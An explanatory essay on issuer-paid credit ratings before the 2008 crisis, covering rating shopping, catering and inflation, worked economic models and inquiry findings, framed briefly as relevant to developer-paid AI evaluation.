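# Issuer-paid credit ratings and rating shopping before the 2008 financial crisis, and what they imply for developer-paid AI evaluation

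## How credit ratings were produced, paid for and used before 2008

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely the holders of a debt are to get their money back. A credit rating agency, usually a private company, assigns the grade after studying the borrower or security. Three American companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the industry. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (2022) puts their combined share of the world's outstanding bond ratings at 95.1 percent in 2019.

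Until about 1970, rating agencies sold their ratings to investors, an arrangement known as investor-pays. Since then they have mostly used issuer-pays, in which the issuer (the company or bank that sells the security) chooses the agency and pays for the rating. In the years before 2008, banks working under this arrangement sold huge quantities of securities built from home mortgages and other debts. A large share of these securities received the top grade, and the agencies later downgraded many of them. Economists still disagree about how much the method of payment distorted the ratings and how much the agencies simply misjudged a new kind of security. A similar question arises in AI, where a developer can choose and pay the outside body that tests its model.

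### What a rating means

The scale that S&P and Fitch use runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to C, with pluses and minuses in between. One step, say from AA to AA-minus, is a notch. Bonds at BBB-minus or above are "investment grade" and those below are "speculative grade", or junk. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, reprint the default rates that Fitch estimated from the history of corporate bonds. A selection:

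| Rating at issue | Default within ten years | Default per year |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| AA | 0.89% | 0.09% |
| A | 1.85% | 0.19% |
| BBB | 3.74% | 0.38% |
| BBB-minus | 7.26% | 0.75% |
| BB | 13.53% | 1.45% |
| B | 27.67% | 3.24% |
| CCC | 48.52% | 6.64% |

At the top of the scale, ten grades cover yearly default rates from 0.02 percent to 0.75 percent, and Coval and colleagues remark on the precision this requires. Such small differences also make a top rating hard to check. Out of a thousand AAA bonds, about two should default within ten years, compared with about nine if all of them really deserved AA. A buyer who holds a few dozen such bonds for a few years will probably see no defaults in either case.

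Some agencies rate debt by the chance of default alone. Others, including Moody's, rate it by expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of the money lost when it happens. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff paper for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, includes Moody's table of idealized loss rates. The agencies stress that they only rank debts from safer to riskier and do not promise a particular default rate.

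The agencies also call their ratings opinions. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reprints a disclaimer in which an agency describes its ratings as "solely statements of opinion" and tells users not to rely on them for any investment decision. The agencies did not audit the information issuers gave them. In a June 2007 registration form, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later quoted in questions to witnesses, Moody's wrote that it lacked the first-hand knowledge to verify issuers' information.

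### Who relied on ratings

Investors relied on the ratings anyway. According to the Senate subcommittee, the complexity of mortgage securities led buyers to use ratings to decide whether they could or should buy. An investor who could not study thousands of distant mortgages relied on the agency's opinion of them to judge whether to buy. Buyers also used ratings to determine whether the rules allowed them to buy.

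In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began to recognise certain agencies as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Bush explains that the SEC wanted only these agencies' ratings to count for regulatory purposes, such as setting the minimum capital that a securities dealer must hold. Capital is the owners' money available to absorb losses, and a dealer needed less of it against a highly rated bond. *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) describes other rules that restricted many banks and pension funds to assets with a sufficiently high NRSRO rating.

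These rules made a rating valuable whether or not anyone believed it. A pension fund manager could buy a AAA bond despite doubting its quality, but might not be allowed to buy an unrated bond that seemed sound. An issuer whose bond had a low rating or none had fewer permitted buyers and so got a lower price. Formal oversight of the agencies began only in June 2007, when the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 took effect. The SEC registered the first ten NRSROs under the act during the following year, when the mortgage market was already failing.

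### Why the issuer came to pay

Bush dates the investor-pays model from 1909. Under it, an agency typically rated bonds without a request from the issuer and sold the ratings by subscription. According to CCB Journal, a publication for company lawyers, the agencies began charging issuers for each transaction in the 1970s, and unrequested ratings then dwindled. By 2000 Moody's and Fitch had almost stopped producing them, while S&P still produced some.

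The usual explanation for the change to issuer-paid ratings is copying. A rating is expensive to produce but nearly free to pass on, so one subscriber could share it with many investors who hadn't paid. Investors could even free-ride without seeing the rating, by watching what subscribers were willing to pay for the rated securities. Cheap photocopying is supposed to have made free-riding intolerable for the agencies, though Skreta and Veldkamp report this only as something people believe.

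Bush adds two commercial reasons for charging issuers. The agencies said subscriptions no longer covered the staff they needed as markets grew larger and more complicated. Issuers that paid would also share confidential information. Before 1970, agencies used the same public information as everyone else, and their ratings did no better than other measures of credit risk. Under issuer-pays, they saw confidential material. When the SEC restricted companies in 2000 from telling some outsiders more than others, it exempted rating agencies, an exemption that lasted until 2010.

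Regulation is the remaining possible explanation for the switch to charging issuers. If buyers need a rating before they may hold a bond, the issuer needs it too and will pay for it. The agencies themselves argued that issuers should pay for access to the market. The fees were small relative to the benefit. Bush cites an estimate of roughly one billion dollars in fees against trillions of dollars of rated issues. But NRSRO status came several years after the agencies began to charge issuers, so it cannot have started the change, though it surely helped to make it permanent.

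These reasons concern who pays, but they don't explain why the payer should also choose the agency. An issuer's influence over an agency comes as much from that choice as from the fee. Bush attributes the pressure on agencies to the choice, because an issuer that dislikes a rating can take the work elsewhere. Yet for some thirty years most observers thought that the agencies' concern for their reputation kept this pressure in check (economists have since compared ratings from before and after the change). Structured finance, in which banks turn pools of debts into new securities, was the hardest test of that belief.

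### One deal, from mortgages to CDO

Suppose an investment bank wants to sell $1 billion of securities backed by subprime mortgages. These are loans to borrowers whose credit was too weak for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy ordinary mortgages. The bank, called the arranger, buys several thousand of these loans from lenders at a discount. *Statement of Richard Michalek*, by a former Moody's employee, explains that lenders accepted the discount because they preferred earning fees on new loans to keeping old ones for the income and bearing their risk.

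The arranger puts the loans into a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity set up only to hold them, which issues bonds called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). If every bond took an equal share of the losses, every bond would get the pool's average grade, which is poor for subprime loans. So the arranger ranks the bonds in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche bears losses until it has nothing left, then the next one up, and so on. The share of the pool that sits below a tranche is called its subordination. If the senior tranche of a $1 billion pool has 12 percent subordination, its holders lose nothing until losses on the loans exceed $120 million.

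The arranger earns more when the cushion is smaller. Investors accept a lower return on senior bonds, so those bonds sell for higher prices. If an agency will grant AAA with a cushion of 10 percent instead of 12, another $20 million of the deal moves into the top grade.

The arranger therefore shows agencies the loan data and a proposed structure before it commits, and learns what rating each tranche would get. If a rating is lower than it wants, it can add subordination, swap some loans, or ask another agency. The New York Times, in a passage that Skreta and Veldkamp quote, reported that a bank at odds with Moody's could "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor", and that it paid only for the rating it wanted. However, an agency sometimes collected a smaller break-up fee for work on a rating that was never published. Rejected previews left little trace. Skreta and Veldkamp point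 out that a tiny change to the structure makes the earlier opinion inapplicable, which in effect hides it. They therefore doubt that requiring issuers to disclose every rating would work.

A company that sells ordinary bonds has much less room to adjust what is being rated than the arranger of a structured deal. A steelmaker can choose among agencies, but it cannot keep changing its business until a rating model produces the result it wants. The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) drew this contrast after staff examined the three big agencies. In a passage quoted in SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*, it describes the arranger as often the deal's main designer, with more freedom to adjust it towards a desired rating and "substantial influence" over which agencies get the work.

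The staff were also concerned about how few arrangers there were. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the SEC reviewed a sample of 642 deals and found 22 arrangers behind the subprime RMBS in it. If all 642 had been subprime RMBS, that would be an average of about 29 deals each. An agency that offended an arranger could lose the fees on many current and future deals, whereas offending a steelmaker would put at risk only the fees on that company's occasional bonds. Structured finance had also become a larger business than corporate bonds. Coval and colleagues note that in 2006 Moody's drew 44 percent of its revenue from structured finance and 32 percent from corporate bonds.

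The tranches below AAA paid well but could be hard to sell. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, became the buyers. A CDO is a vehicle of the same kind whose pool consists of bonds, loans or tranches of other securities. Lynch (2009) reports in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* that a single CDO often held as many as 200 mortgage-backed securities. The CDO's arranger divided this pool into new tranches and took them to the agencies, which rated much of what had been BBB as AAA. According to Moody's figures cited by Coval and colleagues, the share of CDOs that held other structured securities rose from 2.6 percent of total value in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006.

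### How one assumption moves a rating

An agency could ignore whether companies default together when it rated a corporate bond, but not when it rated a tranche. Coval and colleagues show why with an example of two bonds.

In a simple example, two bonds each pay $1, or nothing if they default, and each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting. An issuer pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if neither bond defaults, and the senior claim pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1 percent chance of defaulting (0.1 × 0.1) and the junior claim a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the bonds always default together, the junior claim gives the senior claim no protection, and each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting.

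Between these extremes, the result depends on the default correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent defaults and 1 for defaults that always coincide. Under Coval and colleagues' definition, the senior claim defaults with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ and the junior claim with probability 0.19 − 0.09ρ. The two probabilities always add up to 20 percent, so correlation only shifts risk between the holders. The last column below shows the best grade on Fitch's full scale that the senior claim's default rate allows, if the 10 percent is taken as a ten-year probability.

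| Correlation ρ | Junior defaults | Senior defaults | Senior grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0% | 1.0% | AA-minus |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% | BBB-plus |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% | BBB-minus |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | BB-plus |

An analyst who changes ρ from 0 to 0.2 takes four notches off the senior claim without changing a single fact about either bond.

Repeating the process magnifies the effect. Pooling two junior claims from separate deals, each with a 19 percent chance of default, and dividing the pool again creates a senior claim that defaults only 3.6 percent of the time if all defaults are independent. This new claim is safer than the original bonds. Coval and colleagues also simulate a more realistic deal with 40 pools of 100 bonds, where each bond has a 5 percent chance of default over five years and the correlation within each pool is 0.20. The middle tranche of each pool, which bears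 losses between 6 and 12 percent, earns the lowest investment-grade rating. When the 40 middle tranches are combined into a CDO, everything above its bottom 6 percent earns AAA.

If the bonds' chance of default is 7.5 percent instead of the assumed 5, the CDO's middle tranche drops from AAA to the BBB range. At 10 percent, it loses half its expected payoff and falls below the bottom of the rating scale. The senior tranches of the original pools are much less sensitive: doubling the default probability reduces their expected payoff by about 0.01 percent. The fragile ratings were therefore mostly those on securities built from the middle tranches of other securities, and less those on the senior tranches of ordinary mortgage deals.

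Agencies had little historical data on which to base these numbers. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, and the pools mixed loans from overlapping regions and years, which tend to default together. An analyst could defend a range of correlations in good faith, and the choice within that range was worth a great deal to the client. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that this discretion gives issuers leverage, since they can't press an agency very hard when the guidelines allow only one answer.

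### Inflation, shopping and catering

Three terms recur in the literature on what followed, and the $1 billion deal can illustrate each of them.

Rating inflation means a rating higher than the agency's information and stated standards justify. Suppose an agency's model, run according to its published method, gives 12 percent as the subordination needed for AAA. If the agency grants AAA at 10 percent, it has inflated the rating. An agency that faithfully follows a wrong model has made an honest mistake. Honest mistakes can still push every rating in the same direction, but Skreta and Veldkamp observe that complexity alone would produce errors in both directions. Honest mistakes therefore explain a one-sided pattern only if many raters shared an error, such as underestimating correlation.

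Rating shopping does not require misconduct by any agency. Suppose three agencies study the deal honestly and ask for 10, 12 and 14 percent, and the correct figure is 12. Their average is correct, but the arranger publishes only the rating from the agency that asked for 10, so investors see an opinion that is too favourable. Skreta and Veldkamp also call this result inflation, which is a broader use of the word than the one above.

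In rating catering, an agency whose model requires 12 percent hears that a competitor will accept 10, and relaxes its own assumptions until it can accept 10 too.

A AAA tranche with a 10 percent cushion looks the same to an investor whether the issuer shopped for its rating or the agency loosened its standards. Publishing every preliminary rating would expose shopping but would not fix loosened standards. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that a reform aimed at only one of these problems is unlikely to remove the bias.

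### The downgrades

Moody's and S&P each rated over 10,000 RMBS in 2006 and 2007, according to the Senate subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Within a year, both had downgraded many of them. In July 2007 they downgraded hundreds of subprime RMBS in a few days, and in October Moody's downgraded CDOs as well. On one day in January 2008, S&P either downgraded or put on watch for a possible downgrade over 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs. By 2010 the two agencies had lowered many AAA ratings to junk.

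CDOs built from mortgage and consumer debt fared especially badly. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31 percent of the tranches it had rated in such CDOs, and 14 percent of those initially rated AAA. Coval and colleagues take these figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Of 30 tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 were downgraded from AAA to junk.

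A downgrade is a change of opinion and can happen without any loss to the holder. These counts therefore measure how far the agencies reversed themselves, but cannot distinguish inflated ratings from honest errors. The subcommittee found that the mass downgrades themselves triggered sales of securities that had lost investment grade and helped bring down the market in which investors traded subprime securities.

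## Theory: when shopping and fees bias ratings, and when reputation prevents it

Economists have modelled both rating shopping and deliberate inflation of ratings. Their models can show what each explanation requires, for instance that investors were naive or that the agencies had little future income to lose, but they can't establish what happened in 2006.

### Publishing the best of several honest ratings

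Suppose each agency's rating equals the security's true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent across agencies and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of s and a mean of zero, so no agency is biased. The issuer collects all the ratings and publishes only the highest.

With two agencies, the higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the bias is half the expected gap. The difference between the two agencies' errors is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation s√2. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected gap is 2s/√π and the bias is s/√π, or about 0.56s.

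For three agencies, the distance from the lowest rating to the highest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps, which averages 3s/√π. The highest rating is on average half that distance above the truth, so the bias is 3s/(2√π), or about 0.85s. A fourth agency raises it to 1.03s. Each extra agency adds to the bias, but by less than the one before.

Real agencies study the same loan data with similar methods, so their errors overlap. If the errors have a correlation of r, each one consists of a shared part with variance rs² and a private part with variance (1 − r)s². The issuer can't shop for a better shared part, because every rating contains it. Only the private parts give it something to choose from, and the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r):

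| Correlation r | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56s | 0.85s | 1.03s |
| 0.5 | 0.40s | 0.60s | 0.73s |
| 0.9 | 0.18s | 0.27s | 0.33s |

Suppose three agencies rate a $1 billion mortgage deal, and the cushions they require for a AAA rating vary around the correct figure with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If their errors are independent and the arranger picks the most lenient agency, the cushion will be about 1.7 points too thin on average, and about $17 million of bonds will carry a AAA rating they shouldn't have. If the correlation between the agencies' errors is 0.9, the figure drops to about $5 million.

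Correlated errors protect investors from shopping but leave them more exposed to honest mistakes that the agencies share. At a correlation of 0.9, nine tenths of the variance in each agency's error is common to all of them. If the shared part happens to be optimistic, all three ratings are too high, and publishing every one of them wouldn't reveal the error.

### Why complex securities make shopping pay

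The bias grows with s, which measures how much the agencies disagree. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) base an explanation of the crisis on this relationship. They start by asking why the bias took some thirty years to show if the issuer-pays model was the cause.

Skreta and Veldkamp answer that the mix of securities changed. Issuers sold less than $10 billion of CDOs backed by structured finance in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006. The paper defines a complex asset as one whose ratings contain more noise, so as CDOs grew, agencies disagreed more often. Published ratings would then drift upward even if every agency remained honest.

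In their model, an issuer can buy one or two confidential preliminary ratings, called shadow ratings, and then pays a further fee for each rating it publishes. Investors dislike uncertainty, so a second published rating raises the price they will pay by making them more certain. Hiding the lower of two ratings also raises the price, because it makes investors more optimistic. The issuer compares these two effects when deciding whether to publish both ratings.

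Skreta and Veldkamp summarise the result as a threshold in complexity, below which issuers disclose everything and above which they start to shop, but the pattern in their worked example is more complicated. When there is almost no noise, the issuer publishes a single rating, because a second would be nearly identical and not worth another fee. This does no harm. With somewhat more noise, an issuer holding two typical ratings publishes both. With still more noise, it publishes only the better one, and the bias becomes large. When the noise in a rating is nearly three times as large as the uncertainty about the asset itself, investors hardly respond to ratings, so issuers stop buying them and the bias disappears.

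Rating shopping should do the most harm when ratings are noisy enough to disagree but accurate enough that investors rely on them. Let v be the standard deviation of the asset's payoff and s the standard deviation of each rating's error. An investor who takes a rating at face value gives it a weight of v²/(v² + s²) and gives the remaining weight to her prior estimate. If the issuer always shows the better of two ratings, she overvalues the asset by 0.56s times the rating's weight. This overvaluation is greatest when s equals v, at 0.28v. It falls to 0.13v when s is a quarter of v or four times v.

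The issuer may also choose how complex to make the security. Investors pay more for an asset they understand, so an issuer that had to publish every rating would prefer a simple design. Being able to choose which ratings to publish may lead it to prefer a complex one, because the ratings will vary more and the highest is likely to be higher. Shopping may therefore have caused some of the complexity of securities in this period, though the model shows only that issuers can have this motive.

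All of this depends on Skreta and Veldkamp's assumption that investors do not correct for selection, and read a published rating as if it were the only one anyone had requested. They defend the assumption by pointing out that almost all the past data came from simple assets, for which ratings had been close to unbiased. Even a rational investor who failed to notice that the market had changed would therefore need a long run of bad results before suspecting a problem. They concede that if investors fully understood how issuers select ratings, they would treat every missing rating as bad news, and issuers would end up publishing all of them.

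### Investors who expect shopping

The assumption that buyers are unsuspecting is hard to accept for the whole market, because most buyers of CDO tranches were institutions and the press was discussing rating shopping by 2007. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, therefore assume that every investor is rational. They find that shopping can still survive, but only if investors cannot see which agencies the issuer approached.

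In one of their illustrations, a project costs 1. A good project returns 2 and a bad one returns nothing. Only 40 percent of projects are good, so the average project is worth 0.8, and nobody should finance one without more information. A rating is either high or low and is correct 90 percent of the time. After one high rating, the chance that the project is good rises to 86 percent. A second high rating raises it to 98 percent. If the second rating is low instead, the two ratings cancel out, the chance falls back to 40 percent, and the issuer should drop the project.

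Suppose first that investors can see how many ratings the issuer bought. If it bought two and shows one, they conclude that the other is low, since an issuer with a second high rating would have shown it. Issuers therefore gain nothing by hiding a rating, so they show them all. Economists call this unravelling.

When purchases are secret, an issuer with one high rating sometimes buys a second, hides it if it is low, and sells the project anyway. Investors who see only one high rating can't tell whether the issuer is hiding a low one. In the illustration, issuers whose first rating is high seek a second 68 percent of the time, so by Bayes' rule, 31 percent of issuers showing only one high rating are hiding a low one. Projects with only one high rating showing then fail 29 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent if issuers had to disclose every rating. Projects with two high ratings fail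 about 2 percent of the time.

Investors know these odds, so they pay 1.43 for a project with a single high rating instead of the 1.71 they would pay if they took the rating at face value, and they break even on average. But projects worth 0.8 still get built at a cost of 1, and an issuer that honestly stopped after one rating gets too low a price. Issuers also pay for second ratings that cost more to produce than they are worth.

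That last cost to issuers is income for the agencies. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, when each agency can choose whether to announce that an issuer has bought a rating from it, secrecy is an equilibrium, but openness is not as long as the second agency's costs are not too high. Relying on agencies to volunteer the information would therefore not work very well.

Some evidence fits investors of this kind. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund 2019) found that corporate bonds with upward-biased ratings defaulted more often but also paid higher yields. Corporate bonds are the easier case, though, so buyers of mortgage CDOs may not have been as alert.

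The two models also differ on the remedy. Skreta and Veldkamp have doubts about a rule to publish every rating. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, investors only need to know that the issuer went to the rejected agency, not what that agency thought. Changing the deal afterwards may hide a rating but does not erase that contact, although an arranger could presumably argue that the contact concerned a different deal. The SEC proposed requiring roughly this kind of disclosure in 2009 but never adopted the rule.

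### Agencies that choose to inflate

So far the agencies have reported what they believe. Their standard reply to anyone who suspected otherwise was that lying would be irrational, since a rating agency has nothing to sell except its credibility. One can write the argument as a condition. An agency gains by inflating a rating if

G > δ × p × V

Here G is the income the agency would lose by refusing, p is the chance that investors eventually catch it, V is the value of the future income it would then lose, and δ (between 0 and 1) discounts V for the delay before they catch it.

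To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose the fee is $400,000, the chance of detection is 1 percent, and detection would destroy $100 million of the agency's future income. If detection takes five years and the agency discounts at 10 percent a year, δ is 0.62. The expected cost of inflating the rating is then 0.62 × 0.01 × $100 million, or about $620,000. That exceeds the fee, so the agency is better off being honest.

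However, this result is easily reversed. If the arranger would take one more deal elsewhere after a refusal, G doubles to $800,000 and inflating the rating becomes profitable. If detection is half as likely, the expected cost falls to $310,000 and inflating is profitable even for a single fee.

In structured finance, nearly every term was unfavourable. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reports that in the SEC's sample, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of the subprime mortgage deals, and 11 accounted for 92 percent of the CDOs built on them. G could therefore be many times a single fee. Sangiorgi and Spatt quote a press report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75 percent to 25 percent after it tightened its standards.

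Detection was also unlikely in the short run, because few AAA or AA securities default in good years and the agency can blame any default on bad luck. V may have been smaller than it seemed, because if all three agencies inflate together and their ratings fail together, investors who want to punish one have no better agency to move to.

### When reputation disciplines an agency

The boom in structured finance raised both what an agency could gain by inflating ratings and the future income it stood to lose if caught, so growth alone didn't guarantee honest ratings. Income from other business strengthens the incentive to be honest because it raises only the potential loss.

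*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a formal model to examine the agencies' defence that concern for their reputation keeps ratings honest. Its central result is that reputation works only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some probability that the agency is too lax.

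A much cruder model than theirs shows the effect. Suppose an agency could earn $100 million a year from complex deals by granting every rating that issuers want, or $60 million by rating honestly. It also earns $B million a year from ordinary bonds. Inflating ratings for a year earns it an extra $40 million. If investors catch it, it loses all its income from the next year onwards, which at a 10 percent discount rate is worth ten times its annual honest income. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected loss in millions of dollars is 0.05 × 10 × (60 + B), or 30 + 0.5B. The agency inflates if B is below 20, which means that complex deals make up more than 75 percent of its honest income.

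If the chance of detection falls to 3 percent, the agency inflates whenever B is below about $73 million, and complex products then need to make up only 45 percent of its revenue. If the chance is 7 percent, the agency stays honest even with no other income. Moody's drew close to 45 percent of its revenue from structured finance in 2006, but that match means little because the threshold depends heavily on the chance of detection, which nobody knew.

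Mathis and colleagues also find that, when complex products dominate, an agency always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. Such an agency has the most to lose, but its reputation also makes its inflated ratings worth buying. Bolton and colleagues describe the resulting pattern as a cycle, in which an agency reports accurately to build trust and later exploits that trust by selling inflated ratings. A long record of accuracy, which the agencies had in corporate bonds, would then be poor evidence of how they would behave in a new and lucrative market.

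The model has only one agency, so it has nothing to say about shopping or competition.

### Trusting investors and the effect of a second agency

Bolton and colleagues model rating shopping and rating inflation together. An investment is good or bad with equal probability, and only bad investments can default. The agency receives a private signal that is correct with probability e and offers the issuer a good or a bad report. The issuer pays only if it publishes the report. No issuer pays to publish a bad report, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one.

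The model has two kinds of investors. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore its ratings if it rates everything as good. Trusting investors take ratings at face value. The paper's example is pension fund managers, whose pay depends little on how the bonds perform, and it suggests that rules requiring good ratings may encourage the same attitude. Each investor buys one unit without reliable information and two if she believes the investment is good.

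An agency that inflates its ratings can charge the issuer as much as a good report adds to the issuer's income. Suppose the issuer sells two units to each investor who believes the report, earning 15 per unit, and without a report would sell one unit to every investor, earning 22 per unit. If all investors are trusting, the report adds 2 × 15 − 22 = 8 per investor. If only 80 percent are trusting and the rest buy nothing, it adds 0.8 × 30 − 22 = 2 per investor. Below about 73 percent, the report adds nothing, so the issuer has no reason to pay for an inflated one.

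An agency that inflates ratings also risks its reputation. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied. If the agency's signal is correct 90 percent of the time and bad investments default 40 percent of the time, an agency that ignores a bad signal has a 36 percent chance of being exposed. With 10 in future profits at stake, its expected loss is 3.6. It therefore inflates when all investors are trusting, because it gains 8 by doing so, and tells the truth when 80 percent are trusting, because inflating would gain it only 2.

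Bolton and colleagues expect the most ratings inflation in booms. Defaults are rarer then, which lowers the expected cost of inflating a rating, and investors have less reason to check what they buy, which raises the fee. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro reach the same conclusion in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*. In their model, the value of a reputation depends on fee income, default rates and the competition for analysts, and ratings are less accurate in booms than in recessions.

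Better rating models would not clearly reduce bias. An agency that ignores a more accurate signal is more likely to be exposed, but trusting investors also pay more for a security when they believe its rating is accurate.

The finding by Bolton and colleagues that attracted the most attention is that a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one over a broad range of conditions, even though two agencies produce more information. The reason is the best-of-N problem again. Suppose both agencies are honest and each is right 90 percent of the time. With one agency, a bad investment gets a good report 10 percent of the time. With two, it gets at least one good report 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²), and the issuer publishes only the good reports. A good investment's chance of at least one good report also rises, from 90 to 99 percent. But when the two agencies disagree,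 the investment is as likely to be bad as good, and trusting investors buy two units when they should buy one.

Competition could make the agencies themselves more or less honest. Each of two agencies earns less by inflating ratings than a monopolist would, because a second good report adds less to the price than the first. But each probably also has less future profit to protect. Either effect could be larger, so the argument for a single agency depends mainly on rating shopping. Bolton and colleagues extend the model to two periods, so that reputation arises within it, and find that a monopoly is more efficient under all conditions.

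This result holds only if some investors take a selected rating at face value. The paper also measures efficiency from the viewpoint of a sophisticated investor, as if to protect trusting investors from their own errors, and it doesn't compare a monopolist's prices or effort with those of competing agencies over decades. Its conclusion that dividing a security into tranches serves only to deceive trusting investors seems weaker still, because the investors in its model are risk-neutral, so none has an honest reason to pay extra for a safer slice.

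Bolton and colleagues find that agencies have no motive to inflate ratings if issuers pay them upfront, whatever the rating. Issuers can still hide bad reports, so they must also be required to publish every report they obtain. Agencies that are paid regardless of the result may put less effort into their work, so Bolton and colleagues also recommend outside oversight of the agencies' methods.

### Ratings that buyers want for the rules

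In the models so far, a rating has value because someone believes it. Capital rules and limits on what pension funds may buy make a rating valuable even if no one believes it.

Suppose the rules require a bank to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of BBB bonds and $2 for every $100 of AAA bonds, and that each dollar of capital costs the bank 10 cents a year. A AAA rating then saves the bank 60 cents a year per $100, or $600,000 a year on a $100 million tranche. The bank saves this money even if its own analysts think the bond is BBB. It will share some of the saving with the issuer by paying more for the bond, and the issuer can share some with the agency.

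Opp, Opp and Harris (2010), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model this case with fully rational investors. In their model, issuer-pays can work, and agencies generally publish informative ratings. It fails when the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, because the agency then stops gathering information and sells inflated ratings that help buyers get around the rules. In the published version, they add that a smaller advantage can make ratings more or less informative, but that any such advantage increases the volume of highly rated securities.

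In this account, nobody deceives the buyer. This undermines the reputation condition, because a buyer who wanted the label and got it has no reason to abandon the agency when the bond performs badly. Warning investors about inflated ratings, or publishing every preliminary opinion, would also do little. The losers are the people the capital rules were supposed to protect, such as depositors and taxpayers.

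*Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion with a related model. Some investors in the model are allowed to buy only securities above a minimum quality. Rating inflation increases as that minimum rises and decreases as the underlying pool of assets improves. A rule meant to keep pension funds out of risky bonds can therefore add to the pressure to inflate those bonds' ratings.

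Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that the fault lies in regulators' reliance on ratings, not in issuer payment as critics claim. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, though some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal every rating they buy. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that such regulation made shopping more profitable but think that repealing it wouldn't end shopping, since their own model produces the bias without any regulation. The two positions are compatible if the effect of regulation depended mostly on its scale. A shopping bias could remain modest for thirty years and then cause serious trouble when high ratings became valuable on hundreds of billions of dollars of new securities.

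### Where the predictions differ

The theories disagree most about prices. If investors were unsuspecting, they paid the same for a security with a shopped rating as for one with a sound rating. If they were rational but couldn't see which agencies the issuer had contacted, they paid less for securities with a single rating. If they wanted regulatory relief, they may have paid high prices for securities whose ratings they didn't believe. Economists have tested these predictions on bond yields.

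The number of published ratings is an imperfect test for shopping. A lone rating should be a warning in any model with shopping, and some early studies of mortgage securities did find more downgrades among tranches with one rating. But Sangiorgi and Spatt note that issuers who buy extra ratings so they can choose among them will publish two or three whenever all of them are good. Shopping can therefore be common even in a market where most securities have several ratings.

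The entry of a new agency provides another test, and a few such entries have come close to natural experiments. Shopping and catering could each explain a rise in ratings afterwards, so the test can show that competition raised ratings but not how.

In the table, a dash marks a question that the model leaves out.

| Model | One published rating or several | Boom or bust | Entry of another agency | Disclosure |
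|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skreta and Veldkamp | A single rating on a complex asset is biased upward | Bias follows complexity and lasts until investors notice it | Bias stays the same or rises | Publishing all ratings removes the bias in principle, but issuers can evade the rule |
| Sangiorgi and Spatt | A single rating means more defaults, and investors pay less | – | – | Revealing which agencies the issuer used is enough to end shopping |
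| Mathis and colleagues | – | Inflation when complex products dominate income and the agency's reputation is high | – | – |
| Bolton and colleagues | A single good rating may hide a bad one | More inflation in booms | Often less efficient, because issuers can shop | Ends shopping; ending inflation also requires fees in advance |
| Opp and colleagues | – | Standards follow the size of the regulatory advantage | – | Little effect, since buyers are not deceived |

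## Documents: what investigations and lawsuits found inside the agencies

Emails, minutes and memos from S&P and Moody's show what managers worried about and, in a few cases, what they decided. They add to the evidence from economic models, which can show what an agency might gain by loosening its standards. Three public inquiries obtained such documents, and the Justice Department published more when it settled claims against S&P in 2015 and Moody's in 2017.

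### What the inquiries concluded

The SEC's staff reported first, in July 2008. They found that the agencies had struggled with the growing number and complexity of deals since 2002, and that none had comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs. The agencies did not always document or disclose significant steps in the rating process, or manage their conflicts of interest properly. *SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies' disclosure to investors* (Langton, 2008) quotes the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, as saying that firms without enough staff "often cut corners".

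The staff also published an email from December 2006, which Lynch later used as an epigraph. In it, a manager in one agency's CDO group told a more senior colleague that the agencies were creating a monster, and hoped that "we are all wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The manager evidently thought the market was fragile, but mentioned no client, rating or decision, so the email is weak evidence that anyone inflated a rating.

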